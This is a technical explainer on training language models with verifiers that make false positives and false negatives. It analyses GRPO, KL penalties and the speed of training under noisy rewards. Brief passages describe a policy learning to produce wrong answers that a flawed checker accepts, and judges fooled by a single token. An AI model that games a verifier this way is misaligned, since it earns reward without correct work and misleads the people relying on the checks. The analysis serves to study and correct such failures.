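# Reinforcement learning with verifiers of known false-positive and false-negative rates

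## What does it mean to treat a verifier as a noisy channel?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, the checker usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and for programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

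The checker is a program, or sometimes another language model, and it makes mistakes. One line of theory models it as a noisy channel, a term from communication engineering for a link that takes in one symbol and, with some probability, delivers a different one. Here the symbol is the true verdict on a response, right or wrong, which the checker reports correctly most of the time and flips the rest. Two numbers, the false-positive and false-negative rates, then describe the checker completely, and anyone who knows them can calculate how the flips affect training.

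### From verdicts to updates

The model in training is the policy, written π(y | x): the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. The checker is the verifier, and its verdict is the reward r, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training into four steps. The algorithm samples G responses to the same prompt, the verifier scores each one, the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group, and then it changes the policy's parameters θ by

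Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response yᵢ fastest. The advantage Aᵢ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage means moving the opposite way. The learning rate η scales the whole step.

The simplest choice is Aᵢ = rᵢ. On average, the update then follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is why these methods are called policy gradient methods. Individual updates vary widely around that average, though. On an easy prompt, nearly every response earns a 1, so the algorithm raises the probability of nearly all of them even though the verdicts contain almost no information. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, reduces this variance without changing the average direction.

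PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to supply the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with the second network and used the average reward of the group. This is GRPO, group relative policy optimization:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty: a cost, with weight β, for moving the policy away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which keeps the group mean and drops the division:

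Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group

If the verifier accepts one of eight responses to a problem whose reference answer is 1/2, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The first row below gives the resulting advantages, and the other two rows give them for the same group with two and four acceptances.

| Accepted | Dr. GRPO: accepted / rejected | GRPO: accepted / rejected |
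|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |

When the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

The division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. It raises the sum of the absolute advantages from 1.75 to about 5.3 in the first row, and from 4 to 8 in the even group. The lopsided group grows by a larger factor but still has the smaller total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as loudest on prompts that are nearly decided, which is true of the lone accepted response in the first row but overstates the case for the group as a whole.

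Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length. That division spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, so each token is penalized less. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in response length that people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

They also set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. In earlier work with learned reward models, this penalty kept the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was accurate. They argue that a rule-based verifier makes the penalty unnecessary, but this assumes that the verifier correctly judges any response the policy produces.

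### Two everyday mistakes

In the group with one acceptance, one of the seven rejected responses could have ended in 0.5. That equals 1/2, but a verifier that compares strings rejects it. Gupta and Joshi use the same pair as their example, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a similar one, 12/36 marked wrong against a key of 1/3. A rejected correct response is a false negative. With the right verdict, the group would have had two acceptances, and the response would have received an advantage of +0.75 under Dr. GRPO. Instead it receives −0.125, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. The other seven advantages change too, because all eight responses share a mean. The accepted response gets slightly more than it should, and the six wrong ones get half the penalty they should.

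False positives are wrong responses that the verifier accepts. In programming, for example, a task might ask for the largest number in a list, and a program might start its running maximum at zero. The program works on every list that contains a positive number but wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, so it passes if the tests include no such list. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors of this sort in the tests that come with MBPP, a standard set of short Python tasks. False positives also occur when language models act as judges. Cai and colleagues mention judges that a single well-chosen token can fool, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the accepted response consisted only of a colon.

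### The channel and its two numbers

The true reward r* is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training uses only the observed reward r~, which is the verifier's verdict. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a correct one. The table gives all four cases, with numbers for ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2.

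| | Accepts (r~ = 1) | Rejects (r~ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response (r* = 1) | 1 − ρ− = 0.8 | ρ− = 0.2 |
| Wrong response (r* = 0) | ρ+ = 0.1 | 1 − ρ+ = 0.9 |

The average verdict on a wrong response is ρ+, and the average verdict on a correct one is 1 − ρ−. The gap between them has a name, Youden's index:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

So the average starts at ρ+ and rises by J when the response is correct, which fits on one line:

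E[r~ | r*] = ρ+ + J·r*

Treating a verifier as a noisy channel assumes that the probability it accepts a response depends only on whether the response is correct. Writing that probability as a linear function of correctness adds no further assumption, because there are only two values to fit, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones, and any two points lie on a straight line.

Averaging over everything the policy might produce on a prompt gives E[r~] = ρ+ + J·p, where p is the probability that a response is correct. Subtracting this from the line above cancels ρ+, so the expected advantage, before any division by a standard deviation, is J·(r* − p), which is J times the advantage a perfect verifier would have given. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is exact when the method only subtracts the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, and that GRPO's division introduces another factor.

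For the verifier in the table, J = 0.7. If the policy solves a prompt a quarter of the time, the verifier accepts 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 27.5% of its responses, and 27% of those acceptances are mistakes. On a harder prompt, with p = 0.1, it accepts 17%, and more than half of those are wrong. Acceptance is still informative on the harder prompt, because a correct response is eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one. But the verifier will often make at least one error within a group. If a group has two correct and six wrong responses, the chance that it judges all eight correctly is 0.8² × 0.9⁶, or about 34%.

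The theory uses two error rates because a single overall rate would change with p, the share of correct responses, even when ρ+ and ρ− stay fixed. In this example, the verifier errs on 12.5% of responses at p = 0.25 and on 19% at p = 0.9. The overall rate rises because the verifier misjudges correct responses more often than incorrect ones, and at p = 0.9 most responses are correct.

Youden proposed the index J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests in medicine. Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This equals 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, since sensitivity is 1 − ρ− and specificity is 1 − ρ+. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, as with a coin toss or a verifier that accepts everything (ρ+ = 1, ρ− = 0). When J is negative, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones. Different verifiers can have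 the same J. For example, error rates of 0.3 and 0 give J = 0.7, and so do rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

### What the model assumes

Four assumptions hold the model up.

1. Correctness is binary. Each response is right or wrong, and somebody has settled what right means. Gupta and Joshi note that this is already a choice. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through a faulty argument counts as a false positive.
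2. The rates stay fixed across prompts and throughout training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, let ρ+ and ρ− vary from prompt to prompt in their theory, but use one pair for all prompts in their experiments. Rad and colleagues allow that the rates may drift as the policy changes.
3. Errors are independent given correctness. No other feature of a response, such as its length, format or opening words, changes its chance of a wrong verdict, and an error on one response says nothing about the next. The usual name for errors that depend only on correctness is class-conditional noise.
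4. J is above 0.

The third assumption matters most and is the hardest to believe. If it holds, every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted, so the policy can raise its reward only by being correct more often. If some wrong responses are more likely to be accepted than others, the error is output-dependent, and the policy can learn to produce those responses.

### Known for which responses?

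A deterministic verifier, such as a string comparison, always returns the same verdict for the same prompt and response. If a(x, y) is the probability that the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, then a(x, y) is always 0 or 1 for such a verifier. The false-positive rate ρ+ must therefore be the fraction of wrong responses that pass within some collection of responses, not the chance that a particular wrong response passes. For training, the collection that matters is whatever the policy currently produces.

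In the largest-number task, J can fall sharply when the policy changes, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose 10% of the policy's wrong programs start the running maximum at zero, and the tests catch every other bug. Then ρ+ = 0.1. If the policy changes until half of its wrong programs have that bug, ρ+ rises to 0.5 and, with ρ− still at 0.2, J drops from 0.7 to 0.3. Training encourages this shift because programs with that bug earn a reward and other wrong programs do not.

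Error rates are therefore known only for a particular set of responses, which differs from paper to paper. In simulations, experimenters flip trusted verdicts at chosen rates, so the rates are exact for any response the policy could produce. With a real verifier, they have to measure the rates on a calibration set of responses whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues built their set from training problems with known answers and corrupted half of the answers by altering numbers or inserting bugs. The ρ+ they measured applies to those corrupted answers, and the verifier may accept a model's own mistakes more or less often.

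### Where the model came from

The mathematics predates language models and comes from classification, the task of learning a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The search sometimes misses contraband, and sometimes finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. Their model flips each label independently with the same probability ρ, which is below 1/2. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases then disagrees with the labels at the rate ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·d. This is the same straight line as before, with both error rates equal to ρ and J = 1 − 2ρ. Because the slope is positive, the best rule still has the lowest disagreement rate and enough examples will reveal it, whereas at ρ = 1/2 the slope would be zero and no amount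 of data would help.

That tolerance depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with a model Valiant studied in 1985, in which an adversary picks the errors and learning is possible only when the error rate is low. They say their own model fits cases where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one labels them. In reinforcement learning, the policy selects the examples and the labels change the policy, which has no counterpart in the 1988 setting.

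In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave the two classes separate flip rates, assumed that the learner knows them and that they sum to less than 1, which is the condition J > 0, and showed how to adjust the training loss so that its average under noisy labels equals its value under clean ones. (Their ρ with subscript +1 is the false-negative rate, the reverse of the usage here.)

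Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the idea to rewards, motivated partly by faulty robot sensors. They call the table of flip probabilities a confusion matrix. With two reward levels, it is the table above, and its determinant is J. They had to assume something about how rewards go wrong, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved that corrupted rewards can otherwise mislead every agent.

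The language-model papers came seven years later. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues described the verifier as a "stochastic reward channel" and derived two corrections from that description. Rad and colleagues worked out in January 2026 how the flips affect the course of training, and El Mansouri and colleagues adapted the 2013 correction to GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In May 2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested the third assumption. Its experiments used a simple, controlled task and introduced errors that depended on features of the response. Training was delayed in some runs, stalled in others and collapsed in others. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted well which of these would happen.

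## Do fixed error rates change which policy is best?

Fixed error rates don't change which policy is best if the same pair of rates applies to every prompt and J is above 0. The policy with the highest expected observed reward is then also the policy that is correct most often, so the objective doesn't need to be corrected.

The proof is short. Let p(π) be the success probability of policy π, averaged over the training prompts. As before, its expected observed reward is

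R~(π) = ρ+ + J·p(π)

and for any two policies

R~(π₁) − R~(π₂) = J·(p(π₁) − p(π₂))

The false-positive rate cancels, and multiplying by a positive J cannot change the sign of the difference, so the truly better policy also has the higher observed reward. A verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 compresses the range of expected rewards from 0–1 to 0.1–0.8. Under this verifier, a policy that is right half the time scores 0.45, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.73, and a perfect one scores 0.8.

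This holds for any set of policies, including the limited set that a small model can represent. It also holds locally, because noise only multiplies Dr. GRPO's expected advantages by J and so creates no new local optima. The noise does shrink the steps, which slows training.

Every policy that always answers correctly earns 1 − ρ−, so these policies tie for best, just as they would under a perfect verifier, where each earns 1. Which one training reaches depends on the algorithm. In a simplified model studied by Rad and colleagues, the policy chooses among a few solution methods. When GRPO trains this policy without a KL penalty, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the correct method that was most likely at the start, with or without verifier noise.

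The guarantee fails once errors depend on anything about a response besides its correctness.

### When J is zero or negative

When J = 0, every policy has the same expected observed reward, ρ+, so every policy is optimal and the expected gradient is zero. When J is negative, the ranking of policies reverses, and a policy that is always wrong has the highest expected observed reward.

Rad and colleagues tried both cases on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using about 10,000 Python problems and no KL penalty. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped them at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. Two passes over the data with clean verdicts raised this to 20.8%. With both error rates at 0.5 (J = 0), the model ended at 13.4%. With ρ+ = 0.6 and ρ− = 0.5 (J = −0.1), it ended at 0.16%, so training with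 a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss left it almost unable to solve these problems. The limit on response length may explain part of that drop. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model can write responses that exceed the limit, and their training software gives those a reward of 0 whether or not they were on the way to a correct answer, which would lower J further.

Models sometimes improve even when J = 0. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, amplifies behaviors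 the model already has. Another is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Under either explanation, random verdicts are still uninformative and all policies have the same expected reward. A rise in benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has J above 0.

Swapping accept and reject makes a negative J positive. The swapped verifier accepts a wrong response with probability 1 − ρ+ and rejects a correct one with probability 1 − ρ−, so its index is −J. In the collapsed run, swapping would have changed J from −0.1 to +0.1. This requires knowing only the sign of J. At J = 0, the verifier is equally likely to accept correct and wrong responses, so swapping doesn't help, and neither does measuring the rates more precisely.

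### A KL penalty moves the optimum

Many training runs maximize reward minus a KL penalty, and then the size of J matters as well as its sign. Write π₀ for the starting policy and KL for the divergence of π from it, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. With a perfect verifier, the objective is p − β·KL. With a noisy one, it is

ρ+ + J·p − β·KL = ρ+ + J·(p − (β/J)·KL)

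The constant ρ+ and the positive factor J in front of the bracket do not affect which policy is best, so the best policy is the one that maximizes the clean objective with β/J in place of β. Noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty, so a noisy verifier gives the same best policy as a perfect verifier with a stronger penalty. At J = 0.5, the penalty is effectively twice as strong.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prompt has two types of response, correct and wrong, and the starting policy is correct with probability p₀ = 0.2. The best policy for a reward with a KL penalty has a known form: multiply the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of a correct response are then

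p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(J/β)

The starting odds are 0.25. With β = 0.5 and a perfect verifier, the odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the optimum is p = 0.65. With the same β and J = 0.5, they grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the optimum is p = 0.40.

The gap comes from the penalty for going further. Raising success from 0.40 to 0.65 adds about 0.18 to the penalty, which is worthwhile under a perfect verifier, where reward rises by 0.24, but not at J = 0.5, where it rises by only 0.12.

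The same formula gives the optimum for other values:

| J | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Cells with the same β/J have the same value, for example J = 1 with β = 0.5 and J = 0.2 with β = 0.1. When J is positive, the loss shrinks as β decreases, and the earlier result holds at β = 0. When J is negative, the penalty helps by keeping the policy near its starting point while the reward pushes it toward wrong answers.

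Multiplying β by J cancels the shift. In the example, training with β = 0.25 brings the optimum back to 0.65. This correction requires knowing J, but not the two error rates separately.

### The fixed point of GRPO

GRPO complicates this, because it divides the reward by a standard deviation that changes as the policy improves. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the noiseless case as a sequence of rounds. Each round computes advantages under the previous policy and then finds the policy that maximizes expected advantage minus the KL penalty. An accepted response's advantage exceeds a rejected one's by 1/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the odds after each round are

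p_new/(1 − p_new) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(1/(βσ))

A small constant inside the square root prevents division by zero. The sequence can settle at a fixed point, a success probability that another round does not change.

El Mansouri and colleagues extended the recursion to noisy verdicts. The expected gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong response is now J/σ~, where σ~ is the standard deviation of the observed reward, so the exponent becomes J/(βσ~). To compare this with the clean exponent, they expand the variance:

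σ~² = J²σ² + p·ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)·ρ+(1 − ρ+)

The last two terms are the added variance from the flips. They make σ~ larger than Jσ, so J/σ~ is smaller than 1/σ, and a noisy round ends lower than a clean one starting from the same p. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that the noisy fixed point is strictly lower than the clean one and that longer training cannot close the gap. They also show that every round still ends above p₀ as long as J is positive.

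In the running example, with p₀ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and both error rates at 0.25, the clean recursion goes from 0.2 to 0.97 and then to almost exactly 1. The noisy one goes to 0.67 and then settles at 0.65. Both end higher than they would under the plain reward, because dividing by a standard deviation below 1 enlarges the reward relative to the penalty.

The claim that the noisy fixed point is "strictly lower" needs qualifying. Mroueh points out that the clean recursion can have several fixed points, and that p = 1 is almost always one of them. The proof by El Mansouri and colleagues compares the clean and noisy curves as if each had only one. The highest noisy fixed point is lower than the highest clean one, and the same holds for the lowest, but a noisy fixed point can lie above a clean one. With p₀ = 0.2 and β = 2, for example, the clean recursion settles near 0.41 and has another fixed point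 near 1. With a verifier at ρ+ = 0.5 and ρ− = 0, the noisy recursion also has a fixed point near 1. The difference may also be tiny in practice. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, the highest noisy fixed point is within a millionth of 1.

J alone doesn't determine where GRPO settles, either. With J = 0.5 and β = 0.5 as in the running example, the recursion climbs past 0.99 within six rounds if the verifier makes only false positives, but settles at 0.67 if it makes only false negatives. Without false negatives, the verifier accepts almost every answer from a nearly perfect policy, so σ~ shrinks toward zero and dividing by it magnifies the remaining gap. False negatives prevent this shrinkage. Restoring GRPO's clean optimum therefore means adjusting the standard deviation as well as multiplying β by J, which requires both error rates.

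Mroueh compared the recursion with real training by training a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with β = 0.1 and no added noise. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success probability went quickly to 1 on some problems and oscillated on others, and the recursion can produce both patterns. On problems where it started at 0, it barely moved. The distance to the predicted fixed points shrank for a while and then levelled off. The theory leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, which a few gradient steps do not reach.

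Rad and colleagues reach a similar result by analyzing small gradient steps. In their equations, a KL penalty makes training settle above the starting success probability when J is positive, at it when J = 0, and below it when J is negative. Their better-known conclusion, that noise changes the speed of training but not its outcome, applies without the penalty. Gupta and Joshi use this difference to reconcile that conclusion with the strictly lower fixed point, and they seem right to, because the two results concern different objectives. Experiments that find a lasting loss are harder to interpret. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that an accuracy gap persisted on GSM8K even with many more responses per prompt, which could reflect a shifted optimum or unfinished training.

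### When prompts have different rates

The opening proof also assumed one pair of rates for all prompts. If each prompt x has its own, the expected observed reward is the average over prompts of

ρ+(x) + J(x)·p(x)

The ρ+(x) terms still don't depend on the policy. But J(x) now acts as a weight, so success counts for more on prompts with better verifiers.

If the model could improve on each prompt separately, the weights would be harmless as long as they were all positive. One set of parameters has to serve every prompt, however, and a gain on one can come at the expense of another. Suppose training has to end at one of two policies:

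| | Success on prompt A (J = 0.9) | Success on prompt B (J = 0.4) | True total | J-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Policy 2 is better, but policy 1 earns more observed reward. Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 lowers true reward by 0.3 on prompt A and raises it by 0.4 on prompt B. After weighting by each prompt's J, the loss is 0.27 and the gain is 0.16. Policy 1 earns more observed reward whenever J on prompt B is less than three quarters of J on prompt A.

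Differences of this size do occur. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If it accepted 10% of wrong responses in both quarters, J would be 0.41 and 0.89, almost the values in the table, and training would then favor problems the model already finds easy. They also report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. If false positives are rare in both subjects, a run that mixes the two unintentionally gives science roughly half the weight of mathematics.

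Verifier noise changes how GRPO weights prompts even when the error rates are the same for every prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise multiplies GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt by J·σ/σ~, which varies with the success probability. With a perfect verifier, GRPO weights a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time 2.3 times as heavily as one it solves half the time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Noise therefore removes some of the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues regard that extra weight as a bias, so this change isn't obviously harmful.

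Sharing parameters can also protect a model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. J is −1 on a flipped question, so a model that learned each question in isolation would learn to get those wrong. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Skills learned on the other 60% of questions probably carried over. This protection is not dependable, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

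A prompt usually ends up with a negative J because its answer key is wrong. The verifier then rejects every correct response and accepts the wrong ones that match the key. Gupta and Joshi report that when the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, a correction failed even though it used the true overall noise rates. This is partly because such errors depend on which wrong answer the policy gives. But an overall rate would also fail for a simpler reason. In the two-policy example, subtracting one ρ+ from every reward and dividing by one J changes both policies' totals in the same way, so policy 1 stays ahead. Dividing each prompt's reward by that prompt's own J restores the true totals of 1.4 and 1.5, up to a constant that is the same for both.

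A single known pair of rates can correct a distortion shared by all prompts, such as a reversed sign or an overly strong KL penalty. Correcting distortions that differ between prompts requires rates for each prompt, or at least for each group of similar prompts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating rates by difficulty or problem type. Even then, only a better verifier would help on prompts where J is 0.

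## How much do random errors slow or spoil training?

Without a KL penalty, random errors with J above 0 don't change which policy is best, but they shrink the average update and make each update more random. How much this hinders training depends on how often the policy is already right, and on whether the verifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

### Responses as competing types

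In a 2026 ICML paper, Rad and colleagues sort the possible responses to a prompt into a few types, such as recurring solution methods, each of which is either correct or wrong. Training then resembles natural selection, in that a type gains probability when its advantage is above average and loses probability when it is below.

In the simplest version there is one correct type and one wrong type. Let w = 1 − p be the probability of a wrong answer. Its equation takes three steps:

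1. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ~, where σ~ is the standard deviation of the observed reward.
2. The policy learns only from what it samples. Averaged over its samples, an update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by η·w(1 − w)·J/σ~.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

Together these give

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ~) · [w(1 − w)]²

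where t counts updates. Every factor except J is positive, so w falls toward 0 when J is positive and rises toward 1 when J is negative. At J = 0 only chance moves the policy.

With several correct types and several wrong types, the right-hand side is multiplied by a factor that depends on how the policy spreads its probability among them. The factor is 2 with one type of each kind (η absorbs this constant above) and 0.2 with ten equally likely correct types and ten equally likely wrong ones. Spreading slows training because each sample mainly affects its own type. The most common wrong type loses probability fastest because the policy samples it most often, so the remaining errors become more varied and harder to remove.

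### The last few errors

Near the end of training, when w is small, false negatives make a large difference. If the verifier has them, even a perfect policy receives some rejections, so σ~ settles at √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)). The equation then has the solution

w ≈ √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)) / (ηJt)

Without false negatives, σ~ shrinks along with w. Dividing by it keeps the updates larger, and the error falls faster:

w ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

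Cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many updates under the 1/t law, but only about three times as many under the 1/t² law.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with J above 0 changes the speed of training but not its outcome. They estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. This estimate holds in the middle of training but fails near the end. The table gives solutions of the two-type equation for a policy that starts at 20% success, with time in units of 1/η. All three noisy verifiers have J = 0.7.

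| Verifier | Time to 50% success | To 90% | To 99% | To 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.0 | 8.3 | 23 | 66 |
| ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 29 | 81 |
| ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 69 | 590 |
| ρ+ = 0, ρ− = 0.3 | 3.9 | 13.2 | 76 | 670 |

Dividing by J predicts that noise makes training take 1.4 times as long, which is about right for reaching 50%. Reaching 99.9% takes ten times as long with the verifier that has only false negatives as with a perfect one, and 1.2 times as long with the verifier that has only false positives. Early in training, however, false positives slow training more than false negatives do.

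The claim that noise doesn't change the outcome holds only under several conditions. J must stay positive throughout, and training must use no KL penalty. The policy must solve the prompt at least occasionally at the start, since training can't reinforce a correct response that it never samples. Updates must be small, and the samples must come from the current policy. The equation also treats each prompt separately and describes the average update. Because groups are finite, a real run deviates randomly from this average. Rad and colleagues compare these deviations to genetic drift in a small population and find that their size is proportional to η/√G.

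### What a noisy verdict is worth

The wandering has a price in samples, which a short calculation gives. Let μ = ρ+ + Jp be the verifier's acceptance rate. The variance of the observed reward is μ(1 − μ), and the variance of the true reward is p(1 − p). Their covariance is J·p(1 − p), because being correct raises the expected verdict by J. The squared correlation between the two rewards is therefore

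R² = J²·p(1 − p) / (μ(1 − μ))

Before any division by a standard deviation, verifier noise multiplies the useful part of the average update from n responses by J. The variance of the random part is roughly proportional to the reward's variance divided by n, which noise changes from p(1 − p)/n to μ(1 − μ)/n. Restoring the original ratio of useful to random movement takes 1/R² times as many responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales both parts equally, at least in large groups, so it doesn't change this number.

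The calculation assumes that correct and wrong responses have gradients of similar length. That seems reasonable for long responses, where most of the gradient comes from word choices that have little to do with correctness.

With ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the acceptance rate is 0.45 and R² is 0.1225/0.2475, or 0.495, so training needs about twice as many samples as it would with a perfect verifier. At p = 0.02, the acceptance rate is 0.114 and R² falls to 0.095, so training needs about ten times as many. The table gives this multiple for the three verifiers with J = 0.7.

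| Success probability | ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0 | ρ+ = 0, ρ− = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.5 | 22 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 1.4 | 44 |

False positives harm training most on hard prompts, where most responses are wrong and any of them may pass, while false negatives harm it most on easy prompts. J does not reflect this difference.

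R itself equals J·σ/σ~, the factor by which noise shrinks GRPO's average update. Larger groups can average out the random part of an update, but they don't undo this shrinkage. Compensating for it takes more updates or a higher learning rate.

On hard prompts, false positives can reward wrong answers in groups that would otherwise leave the policy unchanged. At p = 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. A perfect verifier rejects all eight, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. A verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 accepts at least one of the eight with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that wrong answer an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

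When errors are random, each of the eight answers is equally likely to pass by mistake, so the resulting updates cancel out over many groups, though they still move the policy around in the meantime. They don't cancel out if the same kind of wrong answer keeps passing, which is how a policy can learn to exploit false positives that it can trigger.

### Flipped verdicts on programming problems

Rad and colleagues also tested three noisy verifiers with positive J in their experiments on Python problems, in addition to those with J at or below 0 discussed earlier. Each run used groups of eight and lasted 1,410 updates. The policy's success rate started at 12.8%, and the final rates are averages over five runs.

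| ρ+ | ρ− | J | Final success | Gain as share of clean gain | Calculated first update as share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

At equal J, the verifier with only false positives did worse than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their 1/t and 1/t² laws, but under those laws the verifier with only false positives should have done better. The laws also describe a policy that is almost always right, but no run exceeded 21% accuracy.

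The start of training explains the result better. If the verifier accepts k of eight responses, GRPO's update is √(k(8 − k))/8 times the difference between the average gradients of the accepted and the rejected responses. The last column averages this over k for a policy that answers correctly 12.8% of the time, and its values put the four runs in the right order.

With only false negatives, every accepted response is correct, but 73% of groups contain no accepted response and so produce no update. With only false positives, 91% of groups produce an update, but only 17% of the accepted responses are correct. The calculation is crude because it assumes every problem has the same success probability.

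Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are "especially dangerous". For hard problems, this fits both their data and the number of samples needed. For problems the policy nearly always solves, the equation and the number of samples needed both suggest that false negatives do more harm. These runs can't test that because success was still rising when they ended, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where it would have stopped.

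### Flipping whole groups

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched a clean run on MATH-500 despite flipped rewards on 40% of questions. They used PPO with four responses per question and no KL penalty. When they flipped the rewards for a question, they flipped them for all four responses. They tested flip rates from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. At rates below 40% the model did about as well as in the clean run, and at 50% training collapsed.

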